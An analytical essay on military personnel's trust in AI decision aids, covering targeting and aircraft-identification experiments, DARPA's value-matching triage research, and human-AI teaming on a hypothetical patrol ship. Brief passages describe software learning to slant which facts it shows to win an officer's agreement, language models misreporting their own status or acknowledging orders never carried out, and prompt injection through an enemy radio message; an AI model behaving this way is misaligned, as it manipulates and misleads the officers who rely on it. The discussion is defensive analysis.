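*Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, studied a task closer to approving a strike than identifying an aircraft from its tail. Its researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.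 Explanations from the system reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

This is the largest of the military experiments and uses the most realistic software, so it should count as strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the machine proposes, although there are reports of over-reliance in real targeting. But reluctance to approve a strike is an error only if the strike was justified. When many civilians are at risk, an officer who demands more from the AI may be applying the law properly. An explanation that makes that officer more willing to approve is then an improvement only if the recommendation is sound.

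Senior American officers report similar caution. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's accuracy, its autonomy and the number of civilian deaths.

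On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 in the worst cases. International or American regulation raised trust, but whether China or France also used the technology made no clear difference.

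These officers could read the number of deaths in the description before deciding how far to trust the system, but a commander has to decide before knowing it. The technologies also included strike systems and communications relays, so the results show more about what officers want from military AI in general than about how they would respond to a planning program's advice. As with any questionnaire, the trust officers report only roughly indicates how much they would rely on a system.

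In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found behaviour that looks like the opposite of aversion. Participants judged whether people in a simulation were enemy combatants or civilians. A robot then disagreed at random, and participants reversed their judgements in response, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. They trusted the most humanlike robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

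The images in that experiment were deliberately ambiguous, whereas Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only where participants could check the answer. Participants also switched more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds. Together, these results suggest that people defer to a machine mainly when they have little evidence of their own. This reading is tentative because the experiments also differed in participants and task. If it is right, the patrol-ship officer is most at risk of relying too much on the system at night or in rain, when its sensors may also be at their worst.

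### What training achieves

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the cadets' result as a success for training. West Point teaches AI to every cadet and made "The Human and the Machine" the theme of its 2024–25 academic year. But the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. The two groups also differed in who had chosen to be there, in nationality and in how many had a technical education (59 percent against 36), and they were surveyed three years apart, with ChatGPT appearing in between. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

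If the training did work, it could have made cadets rely less on advice overall, or made them better at choosing which advice to follow. Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public in both versions of the overall rate that the paper gives (14 percent against 23, and 6.5 percent against 11.6).

The cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. They did so about equally for human and AI advisers. This habit is useful when claims about testing are true, but it could not help them in the experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the label. An adviser with "extensive testing" was wrong as often as any other. Responding to claims about testing is also a different skill from recognising a bad recommendation from a well-tested system.

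Lower reliance alone can make decisions worse. Suppose an officer and the system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 and the officer in 20. An officer who accepts 60 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice ends up correct in 48 + 14 = 62 cases. A course that teaches only suspicion might halve both acceptance rates, which would leave the officer correct in only 24 + 17 = 41 cases. A course that halved only the acceptance of wrong advice would raise the total to 48 + 17 = 65.

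A navy that tracked only automation bias would rate both courses equally. This risk is real, since Li and colleagues found that people they warned about an overconfident AI also rejected more of its good advice. Because the count of aversion at West Point is doubtful, nobody can yet tell which kind of course the cadets' education resembles.

A proper trial would assign cadets to the course at random, test them with right and wrong advice, score only the cases where they and the AI disagree at first, and test them again some months later. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best remedies for automation bias get people to verify the output. Drilling an officer to check the radar before accepting a rating might therefore help more than a lecture on neural networks. That would fit the finding that AI knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice, though no experiment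 here has compared such drills with lectures.

### From a twelve-minute survey to a war

A cadet loses nothing by misidentifying an aircraft on a survey, but a commander who makes the same mistake may lose a ship. Fear could make the commander either check more or accept the first available answer. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey left out the anxiety and lack of sleep that go with a crisis.

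The advice in the aircraft test was right only about half the time. Fielded software should be right much more often, and if steady accuracy encourages people to stop checking, the experiment may well understate automation bias on a real ship's bridge. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice. Participants got no feedback on the advice, so they never learned when the AI was wrong, and the experiment can't show how officers behave after they discover a mistake.

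In a paper for the US Army War College, Pfaff warns that officers can lose the skills they leave to AI and find them hard to recover when they need them. A cadet who checks a system's advice carefully during one short test may also check less after two years with a system that is nearly always right.

Commanders also rarely decide alone. A staff officer may filter the machine's output before the commander sees it, or a superior may order everyone to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the resulting errors, and testing individuals will not reveal them. They suggest laboratory experiments with teams. The most informative version would probably be an exercise lasting several days, in which a staff uses software that is right 95% of the time and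 then, without warning, is wrong about something important.

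## Adapting to a decision maker's biases and preferences

Courses and exercises are meant to change how officers use a system, but software can also adapt to the officer. It can correct the officer's errors, for example by pointing out evidence that this officer tends to overlook, or it can match the officer's values, for example by recommending the cautious option to a cautious person. People often confuse these two aims, which can conflict because a program that copies an officer's past decisions also copies the mistakes in them.

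### Judging what is the case and choosing what to do

In *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt (2024) divide military decisions into two kinds. In an inference-based decision, a person combines cues to judge what is the case. Crews sometimes get this wrong by reporting one threat near their vehicle as two. In a value-based decision, a person weighs the consequences of several options, such as a safer route and a faster one.

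Later facts can show that a judgement was wrong, but two competent officers can agree on the facts and still choose differently because they weigh the losses differently. Suppose the patrol ship is guarding a tanker when the small boats approach. The officer can stay or turn away, and turning away avoids any attack but leaves the tanker unguarded. The morning and afternoon officers both count an attack on the ship as a loss of 10, but the morning officer counts leaving the tanker as a loss of 2 and the afternoon officer counts it as 4. Turning away is better when the chance of an attack times 10 exceeds the loss from leaving, so the morning officer should turn away when the chance is above 20 percent and the afternoon officer when it is above 40. At 37 percent, the morning officer would be right to turn away and the afternoon officer would be right to stay.

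If the afternoon officer overestimates the chance at 54 percent, however, they will also turn away, even though the tanker was worth staying for by their own values. Correcting the estimate would help, but a program that had learned to copy this officer would recommend turning away.

A record of decisions doesn't show whether a bias or a preference produced them. For example, an officer who always turns away may overestimate the danger or care little about tankers. To tell these apart, the software has to collect the officer's estimate of the danger separately from the decision, or its designers have to test officers on cases where the facts are settled and only values differ.

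Kox and colleagues see a use for AI in both kinds of decision. It can filter and combine information for judgements. For choices, it can compare the consequences of many options and keep long-term goals in view when people under pressure would drop them. But they want a person to make the choice, because in their view AI does not take the context into account.

### From past decisions to a changed display

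Suppose the afternoon officer tends to fix on the first hypothesis. The system first builds a profile of the officer during exercises by recording their estimate before and after each new piece of evidence and comparing the change with the one the evidence justified. When the evidence should have cut the odds of an attack to a quarter, this officer cut them to about half.

The system then predicts the officer's next judgement. At sea, the first rating puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent (odds of 7 to 3), and the officer accepts it. A camera then shows people hauling nets, which is four times as likely if the boats are fishing, so the chance should fall to about 37 percent. Based on the profile, the system expects the officer to only halve the odds, which gives about 54 percent. Whether this officer leaves the tanker depends on that difference, so it is worth interrupting.

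The system can now change what the officer sees, the order of the information, the questions it asks or the option it recommends. It can also make these changes to match one of the officer's values, as the last column of the table shows for an officer who prioritized the tanker on earlier patrols.

| What the system changes | To correct the officer's error | To match the officer's values |
|---|---|---|
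| Information shown | Lists the evidence for fishermen beside the evidence for an attack | Adds the tanker's position and speed |
| Order | Shows the camera picture before the old rating | Puts plans that protect the tanker at the top |
| Question | Asks what the officer would expect to see if these were fishermen | Asks whether the tanker is still the priority |
| Recommendation | Send the helicopter to look before deciding | Stay with the tanker |

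None of the corrections in the table alters the evidence, but a cruder program might exaggerate it. This officer treats evidence with a strength of four as if it had a strength of two, the square root. If the program claimed that the nets were sixteen times as likely with fishermen, rather than four, the officer would arrive at the correct 37 percent. But if the officer gave the claim its full weight, the odds of an attack would fall to 7 to 48, or about 13 percent, and the officer might dismiss a real attack. Anyone who discovered the exaggeration would also have good reason to distrust the program's other figures.

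The profile may be wrong. Perhaps the officer discounted the camera during exercises because it often mistook oars for nets. In that case the apparent bias reflected sound knowledge, and the correction would override it. Asking the officer about a few of those judgements would probably reveal this sooner than recording more of them.

### Measuring a medic's values

In the Moment, a programme of the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has tried to match values more systematically. It began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) names Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology as the contractors that would identify and measure the attributes behind people's decisions. Turek (2024) of DARPA explains that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult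 decisions to an algorithm.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios with several possible answers, each labelled as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion, fairness, keeping to protocol, or moral desert (roughly, whether a casualty's conduct should affect their priority). In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unadapted program prioritises the thief because of the injuries, but with moral desert set high, it prioritises the other person and cites their greater "moral merit".

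Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the contractor's program chooses between options. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the program then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 for moral desert, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other person first at 0.9. The distances from the medic's score are 0.1 and 0.7, so the program chooses to treat the thief first. For a medic who scores 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so it chooses to treat the other person first.

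Scoring each medic reliably is harder. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) used short dilemmas that each targeted one attribute, such as the weight a medic gives to saving the most lives or to survivors' later quality of life. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per person in each scenario, but they used fewer. They also recorded how much each person's answers varied, because someone who usually tries to save the most lives may make exceptions.

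To compare a person with a program, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of choice are identical and rises as they differ. If P and Q are the two patterns and M is their average, the divergence is

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one pattern departs from another. In a simplified case, a medic chooses to save the most lives in 8 of 10 dilemmas and a program does so in 2 of 10. The divergence is then about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the program also does so in 8 of 10, the divergence is 0, even if medic and program make their exceptions for different casualties and so disagree in four of the ten cases.

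### What the triage experiments found

Cohn and colleagues first tested the link between matching and trust with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant relationship. They thought that about 12 dilemmas per attribute had been too few, and that the scenarios had left people unsure how to apply their own priorities. For the next experiment, they added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. The score also helps separate values from judgements, because if two medics see the same score and still choose differently, it is less likely that one of them misread the injuries.

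In that experiment, people trusted a program more, and were more willing to delegate to it, when it matched them on saving the most lives. Matching on quality of life had no consistent effect. Cohn and colleagues then devised a new scoring method that used a larger group's answers as a reference, and found the effect for both attributes. Because they changed the scoring after seeing a disappointing result and applied it to the same experiment, the finding on quality of life needs testing in a new experiment.

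Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made a choice and later saw a simulated decision maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. When the choices agreed, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. According to the abstract, explanations had the greatest effect among people who already agreed with the AI, but in the results explanations had no statistically significant effect, either alone or combined with agreement.

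McVay, de Visser and colleagues, from the programme's evaluation team, report stronger evidence in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study of 64 American military medical staff. They measured how much each person favoured casualties who were not to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. These scores also predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order of treatment, so they seem to reflect stable tendencies.

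Participants then rated programs that matched them closely, matched them poorly or had not been adapted at all. They tended to trust closer matches more, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so matching accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Yet participants chose the matched program over the unadapted one in 85 percent of forced choices, which is possible because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. These choices also don't show whether the medics would rather have made the decision themselves.

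In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists four attributes: merit, affiliation, potential quality of life and quantity of life. Merit might concern whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. Affiliation concerned whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable.

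The British participants worked through scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. An AI simulated a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not. They reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. Dstl told them only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. Dstl expects the trials to help answer questions about AI and trust, but it does not appear to have published any results.

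Cohn and colleagues also concealed whether a human or an AI had made the decisions. This keeps people's opinions of AI from influencing their ratings, but an army could hardly hide the software from medics who use it every day. Medics may be less willing to hand casualties to a machine when they know it is one, however closely it matches them.

### A program that medics accept may still decide badly

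These experiments measured trust and willingness to delegate, but not whether casualties would have fared better. That would have been hard to measure because the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas with no agreed right answer.

Parts of a decision can still be right or wrong. A program may share a medic's priorities exactly but misread the patient's blood pressure. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. Kitware's simulated casualties came from a model of human physiology, so researchers could in principle count how many would survive under each program's decisions.

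Accuracy matters more as people hand over more of the decision. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security and aims to delegate decisions with the human out of the loop. One target is to raise the preference for matched programs over unadapted ones from 60 to 85 percent. A contractor could reach 85 percent with a program that medics find agreeable, even if it assesses their patients incorrectly.

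### Blaming the wrong adviser

People who change their behaviour after a failure may change the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game in which the player commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players made decisions once a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each decision. The effects were delayed and depended on both defence and attack, so it was hard to tell which decision had caused a defeat.

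Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, who played six games each. Defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, since each aircraft lasted no more than two minutes after launch. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived.

After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead. They were much less likely to do so after a good game, and the outcome had a statistically significant effect on changes in attack timing (p = 0.002). Players also became more cautious overall after heavy defeats than after big wins (p = 0.043), but Parakh and Feigh found no reliable difference when they included milder results. They conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and therefore the wrong adviser.

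The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect. The researchers asked players about each adviser but did not analyse the answers, and the "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games. Their main analyses count changes of strategy, and they do not describe adjusting for how many games began with each strategy, so some of the differences may reflect how common each strategy was.

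Still, the game shows how a profile could go wrong. A system that matched preferences might record that a player likes to attack late after a defeat and start recommending it, whereas one that corrected errors would show the player that the carrier took most of its damage after the defenders had run out. Parakh and Feigh recommend displays that show what each decision contributed and guidance that adapts to each person's biases, but they tested neither.

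### Entrenched bias, false warnings and manipulation

Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that matching can amplify a person's biases. A medic who cares strongly about quality of life may give patients with severe disabilities a low priority, and a program matched to that medic would do the same with every casualty it handled. Some preferences are also unacceptable even when there is no agreed right answer. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. A program that puts a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded enemy breaks that rule, even if the medic would make the same choice. Cohn and colleagues therefore want personal preferences to supplement doctrine without overriding it.

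Even within the rules, someone has to decide whose values the system should follow. If the patrol ship's system matched each officer's values in turn, it would recommend leaving the tanker at 11:55 and staying with it at 12:05, even if the chance of an attack stayed at 37 percent. The captain could avoid this by setting one priority for the whole ship, which would require no personal profiles.

Correcting a user's errors raises a different difficulty, because the system has to detect them and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the officer fixes on the first hypothesis in 20 of 100 situations. The system detects 80 percent of these cases, but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 80 situations. It then gives 16 correct warnings and 16 false ones. An officer who finds half the warnings wrong may well stop reading them.

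A stored profile could also help someone manipulate the officer. Kox and colleagues describe hypernudging, in which software collects information about people's preferences and weaknesses and uses it to steer their choices without their noticing. Mostly companies have used it so far, but Kox and colleagues warn that a state could use it to influence an enemy's soldiers or civilians. An enemy who knew that the afternoon officer fixes on the first hypothesis could send a few real fishing boats ahead of the attack craft, so that the officer would assume the attack craft were fishing boats too.

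The ship's own software could manipulate the officer without enemy involvement. If developers reward the software whenever an officer accepts a recommendation, it may learn which facts to show first to get this officer's agreement. The officer would then be deciding from a slanted selection of facts, even if all of them were true.

### Possible safeguards

Disclosure would let officers see their profiles and know when the system had changed something because of those profiles. The afternoon officer could then explain that the camera had been unreliable in the exercises. But Kox and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough against such sophisticated techniques, and also want stronger privacy law and regulation. Disclosure may also make officers overcorrect. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants rejected more good advice after a warning about the AI's confidence. Similarly, an officer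 warned about fixing on first impressions might abandon a correct one.

Officers could also limit how the system adapts to them. This works well for values, since an officer can tell the system to put the tanker first and withdraw the instruction later. It works less well for errors, because an officer who is certain that the boats are hostile sees no need to be challenged. One remedy is to agree at dawn that the system may ask one challenging question about each group of boats. Officers could also have their profiles deleted after each patrol, so that an enemy would have less to steal. But if a reliable profile requires dozens of decisions, a single patrol may not provide enough.

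The most promising safeguard is to let the system adapt the process but not the conclusion. It may change the order of the evidence or ask a question, but it may not alter the rating or hide a fact. Whoever controls the order can still affect the decision, since Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people relied on an AI more when the first suggestion they saw from it was correct. The navy could check for slant by testing the system with officers who lean in opposite directions. The system should question an officer who has settled on "fishermen" as hard as one who has settled on "attackers".

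If the system only changes the process, however, it may not need a profile. It makes sense to ask almost any officer what they would expect to see if the first hypothesis were wrong, and reflection machines already choose questions based on the facts of the case. Researchers could test whether profiles help by asking one group of officers the same question every time, a second group questions chosen from their profiles, and a third group no questions, then comparing the groups' accuracy and the time they took. Unless the profiles clearly improved the results, a navy would have little reason to record its officers' weaknesses.

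A similar approach may work for values. McVay and colleagues suggest studying whether their programs could help decision makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action. On the patrol ship, the system could show that an officer who counts leaving the tanker as a loss of 2 should turn away once the chance of an attack passes 20 percent, while one who counts it as a loss of 4 should wait until it passes 40 percent. Either officer could use this display without the system having to identify who was on watch.

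## What a machine would need to be a team member

A display that works the same way for every officer is a tool. An officer can rely on it heavily, as a soldier relies on a map, without forming a team with it. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming adopts a definition by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, in which team members depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. Guns, helmets and maps do not meet this definition. Neither does a group of people who each report to a superior and get separate orders, such as lookouts who call out bearings to the bridge but never coordinate with each other.

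*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of dependence. Dependence is hard when one partner cannot do a task without the other, and soft when the partner could manage alone but would do better with help. On the patrol ship, only the program can follow forty contacts at once, and only the officer can hail the boats by loudspeaker. Either of them could work out which boat is leading, but they might do it faster together. In the group's earlier work, hard dependence alone did not make people regard a robot as a team member.

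A common goal is hard to define for software, which has nothing to gain or lose. The committee avoids the problem by asking what a member must do, know and contribute. Suppose the officer says that protecting the tanker now matters more than protecting the warship. A program that shares the goal in this practical sense starts watching the approaches to the tanker without an order for each camera. The committee therefore expects a machine on a team to have some freedom to act and to do work that others depend on.

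### Seeing, predicting and redirecting each other

*Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) lists requirements for a machine team member, drawn from Klein and colleagues (2004) and Johnson and colleagues (2014). The requirements include observability, predictability and directability. The researchers tested their ideas with simulated robots, so any judgement about whether language models meet these requirements has to be based on how those models work and on tests made for other purposes.

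Observability means that each partner can see what the other is doing and whether it is able to continue. In an exercise, trainers could cover one camera and a minute later ask the officer which side of the ship the program cannot see. If the officer doesn't know, the program fails. A language model will describe its own status fluently, but it generates that description like any other text, and the Anthropic researchers found that models often left out what had influenced their answers. The ship's system should therefore pass if ordinary software reads the camera's status directly and shows it on the screen, but not if the officer has to rely on the model's description alone.

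Predictability means each partner can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Van den Bosch and colleagues tested this by asking people to draw the route their robot would take across a map with patches of mud that slowed it down. At the end of their work together, when the robot should have learned to avoid mud, 14 of 44 people still drew a route through it. On the ship, trainers could pause an exercise and have the officer write down what they expect the program to do next.

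Language models can be hard to predict because they usually choose each word partly at random, and a small change in a prompt's wording can change the answer. Trainers should describe the same five boats to the model twenty times in slightly different words and count how often the rating changes. Designers can reduce the randomness, but a software update may still change behavior the crew had learned to expect.

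Directability means that each partner can change what the other does. The officer tells the program to leave the leading boat and watch the two at the rear. The trainers then check whether the cameras have moved to those boats and are still on them ten minutes later. Language models are strongest on this requirement because they accept orders in ordinary sentences, as COA-GPT does. Trainers should still check the cameras rather than rely on the reply, since a model can acknowledge an order that the equipment never carries out.

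A language model can also be too easy to direct. It receives orders and information as the same kind of text, so it might obey an enemy's radio message recorded in the ship's log. This attack is known as prompt injection, and a thorough test would include it. The program also needs a way to redirect the officer, such as an alert that nobody has hailed the boats.

### Models of oneself and the partner

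Van den Bosch and colleagues expect each team member to keep a model of the task, of its own abilities and of its partners. Trainers can test the program's model of its own abilities by showing it boats half hidden in fog, a condition in which it has often been wrong. The program passes if it lowers its confidence by about the right amount or hands the judgement to the officer. A language model can repeat a limitation its designers have described to it, but its training contains no record of how often it has been wrong on this ship, so other software would have to keep that record and supply it.

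A staged scenario can test the program's model of its partner. The officer sees the boats heading west and leaves for the chart room, and while the officer is away the boats turn north. The program passes if it infers that the officer still believes the boats are heading west and mentions the turn as soon as the officer returns.

Language models can often solve such puzzles in writing, when the text states who saw what. On the bridge, nobody writes down what the officer has seen, so the system would need some record of when the officer was looking at the screen. It would also have to use its conclusion about what the officer has seen without being asked. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that in complex tasks, even people need effort and experience to apply what they know about another person's mind.

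### Common ground and its repair

Partners have common ground when they share knowledge and assumptions and know that they share them. Armies already check for this with two kinds of briefing, which Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe as part of how commanders keep control. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and outline their tasks. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out those tasks, including routes, timing and risks. Madison and colleagues give the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003 as an example of what can happen without face-to-face briefings. Units relied on radio and misunderstood each other, and an American A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly fired on a Marine unit.

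A program could give both briefings. A language model would restate the order well, but it could do so by rephrasing the text without understanding it. The officer should therefore ask about a case the order leaves open, such as what the program will do if the tanker turns back to port. An answer that follows from the order's purpose is better evidence of understanding than a fluent summary.

Common ground also breaks down during work, and the partners then have to notice the breakdown and repair it. Suppose the officer uses "the leader" for the boat in front, while the program uses it for the boat with the highest rating. When the officer orders a camera onto the leader, the program passes if it asks which boat the officer means. A language model can usually correct a misunderstanding once someone points it out. It is less certain that it would notice this one unprompted. If it guessed confidently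 instead of asking, it would appear to understand until the camera turned to the wrong boat.

People also fill such gaps with guesses. One participant in the 2025 experiment saw the robot drive through mud and assumed that robots, but not humans, were allowed to.

A language model without added memory may lose everything it has agreed with the outgoing officer when the watch changes. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026) addresses this problem for robots by using a record of earlier collaboration. On a ship, the relieving officer would also need access to the record, since otherwise only the program would have a record of what the outgoing officer had agreed.

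### Playbooks and team design patterns

Partners who agree beforehand on who does what need to talk less when the boats arrive. Researchers working on uncrewed aircraft borrowed the idea of a playbook from team sports. The person and the machine share a model that breaks the task into smaller tasks, and they name common ways of doing it, called plays. On the patrol ship, the play "screen the tanker" might put the ship between the boats and the tanker, send the helicopter to look, and have the officer hail the boats at two miles. The officer can start the whole play with one command or change one part of it, for example by keeping the helicopter on deck.

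A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a kind of work, including the drawbacks of that division. *Meaningful Human Control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) describes remote control as one such pattern. Remote control suits a skilled operator and a machine with little ability to act independently. It provides a single clear point of control but gives the operator a heavy workload. The description also includes ratings, from 0 to 1, of how engaged each party is in a task. The operator is rated 1.0 for steering, while the machine is rated 0.1 for steering and 1.0 for carrying out instructions.

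The same template can guard against a missed handover, which leaves a boat with nobody tracking it.

| Part of the pattern | Handing over a boat |
|---|---|
| Use when | The program cannot classify a boat and the officer may be able to |
| Who takes part | The program, the officer and a second watchkeeper |
| What happens | The program calls out the boat's number and marks it on the screen. It keeps tracking the boat until the officer repeats the number. After 15 seconds without a reply it calls again, and after 30 seconds it calls the second watchkeeper |
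| Positive effect | Somebody is tracking the boat at every moment |
| Negative effect | The calls may interrupt the officer at a bad time |
| Engagement in tracking | The program stays at 1.0 until it hears the number, then drops to 0.1 |

Suppose the officer is on the radio when the program offers the southernmost boat. Thirty seconds later, the second watchkeeper repeats the number and takes over. In that time the boat travels about 185 metres at 12 knots, which is probably acceptable, but about 540 metres at 35 knots, so the designers might shorten the wait for fast boats. They can discover this before the ship sails if they write the pattern down.

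The officer calls a play during an operation, whereas designers use patterns beforehand to compare arrangements. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) use patterns to set out different ways of keeping people in control. They regard control as extending over time and including decisions made before an operation. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) suggest that army staffs could keep libraries of patterns as templates for their standard procedures, and they list creating patterns efficiently for command work as an open research problem.

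Both methods depend on someone having foreseen the situation. An enemy who watches the ship run "screen the tanker" several times can also learn the play and use one group of boats to draw the warship away from a second group.

### Learning to work together

In co-learning, the partners adapt to each other and learn together over repeated work. Some of this happens without planning, as when the program learns to show a boat's wake first because the officer always checks it. Partners may be unaware of such habits and then cannot pass them on, so *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* proposes that they describe the habits in a common language. Designers can also plan the learning by adding activities that reveal what a partner does not know.

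The 2022 experiment by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested planned activities of this kind. Each participant worked with a robot in a simulated earthquake zone to find victims and bring them to a command post. Only the participant could treat the injured, and only the robot could clear debris. Participants believed that the robot was autonomous, but a researcher in a side room controlled it according to a strict protocol, because the software of the time could not perform the robot's role.

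Midway through the first run, a second earthquake struck. Participants knew they had to inspect nearby buildings again, but the robot's model lacked this rule, so the robot carried on as before. After this run, 16 of the 31 people in the analysis did two learning activities. They read a report of the beliefs and goals behind the robot's puzzling behaviour, then completed a rule beginning "if an earthquake hits" to teach the robot what to do. Thirteen of the 16 wrote a correct rule. The other 15 went straight to the second run.

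Afterwards, all 16 could correctly explain what the robot had done after the earthquake, compared with 6 of the other 15. In the second run, both groups were faster and saved more victims, or saved them in better condition. But the learning activities did not improve team performance or people's ratings of how smoothly they had worked together.

One reason is that, by design, the robot responded correctly to the earthquake in both groups in the second run, even if nobody had taught it to or someone had written a wrong rule. The lesson could therefore improve results only by changing what the person did. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues add that the robot worked well enough to need few commands, so people may have supervised it more than they worked with it.

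The robot behaved the same way for everyone, but nine of the 16 people who had done the activities described it as better in the second run, while only two of the others did. Teaching a machine may make people think more highly of it even if it hasn't learned from them. A navy that lets officers teach its software should therefore check afterwards whether the software has changed.

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the idea again in 2025 with an autonomous robot and 45 participants, some from the Netherlands Defence Academy. One group had to learn from the robot's behaviour, for example by noticing that it stood still in doorways before an earthquake. For the other group, the robot also explained itself or asked them to do something, and a message from headquarters could prompt them to reflect. In this second group, 78 percent learned to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with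 36 percent of those who only watched.

People who got explanations were also caught in the open less often, but this was the only performance measure that clearly improved, and it is almost the same as what the explanations taught. They reported a higher mental load (9.7 out of 20, compared with 6.6 for people who got no explanations). An officer facing the boats may not have that attention to spare, which is a reason to teach during quiet hours.

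Most of the evidence concerns what people learn from the machine. In the 2022 experiment the robot learned nothing, and in 2025 van den Bosch and colleagues chose to study the human side first. Language models now make it much easier for an officer to teach software in ordinary sentences, so the mistake made by the three people who taught a robot a wrong rule matters more. On a ship, a second officer could approve each new rule before it took effect.

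NATO C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* calls for people and machines to learn from each other, but warns that they may converge on the same way of thinking. If the officer and the program have both learned to treat slow boats as harmless, neither will correct the other. The centre recommends regular outside calibration and more varied scenarios.

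### A simulated team

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) studied co-learning using a computer model, without human participants. They used system dynamics, a method that represents a situation as quantities that rise and fall at rates depending on one another. The six quantities in their model are the person's expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the authority delegated to the AI, and the person's mental workload.

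In an invented scenario, a planner and an AI assess a plan to disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour with a cyberattack. They judge whether the attack would be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In the first half hour of the simulation, the two learn from each other and the AI gains authority. Trust then collapses, the AI loses its authority, and the balance turns negative. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, so the result is to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

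In their example, authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, this gives a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority rises. Maathuis and Cools intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps. But if uncertainty jumped from 0.35 to 1 and the other values stayed the same, the rate would still be about 0.02, so authority would keep rising, but more slowly.

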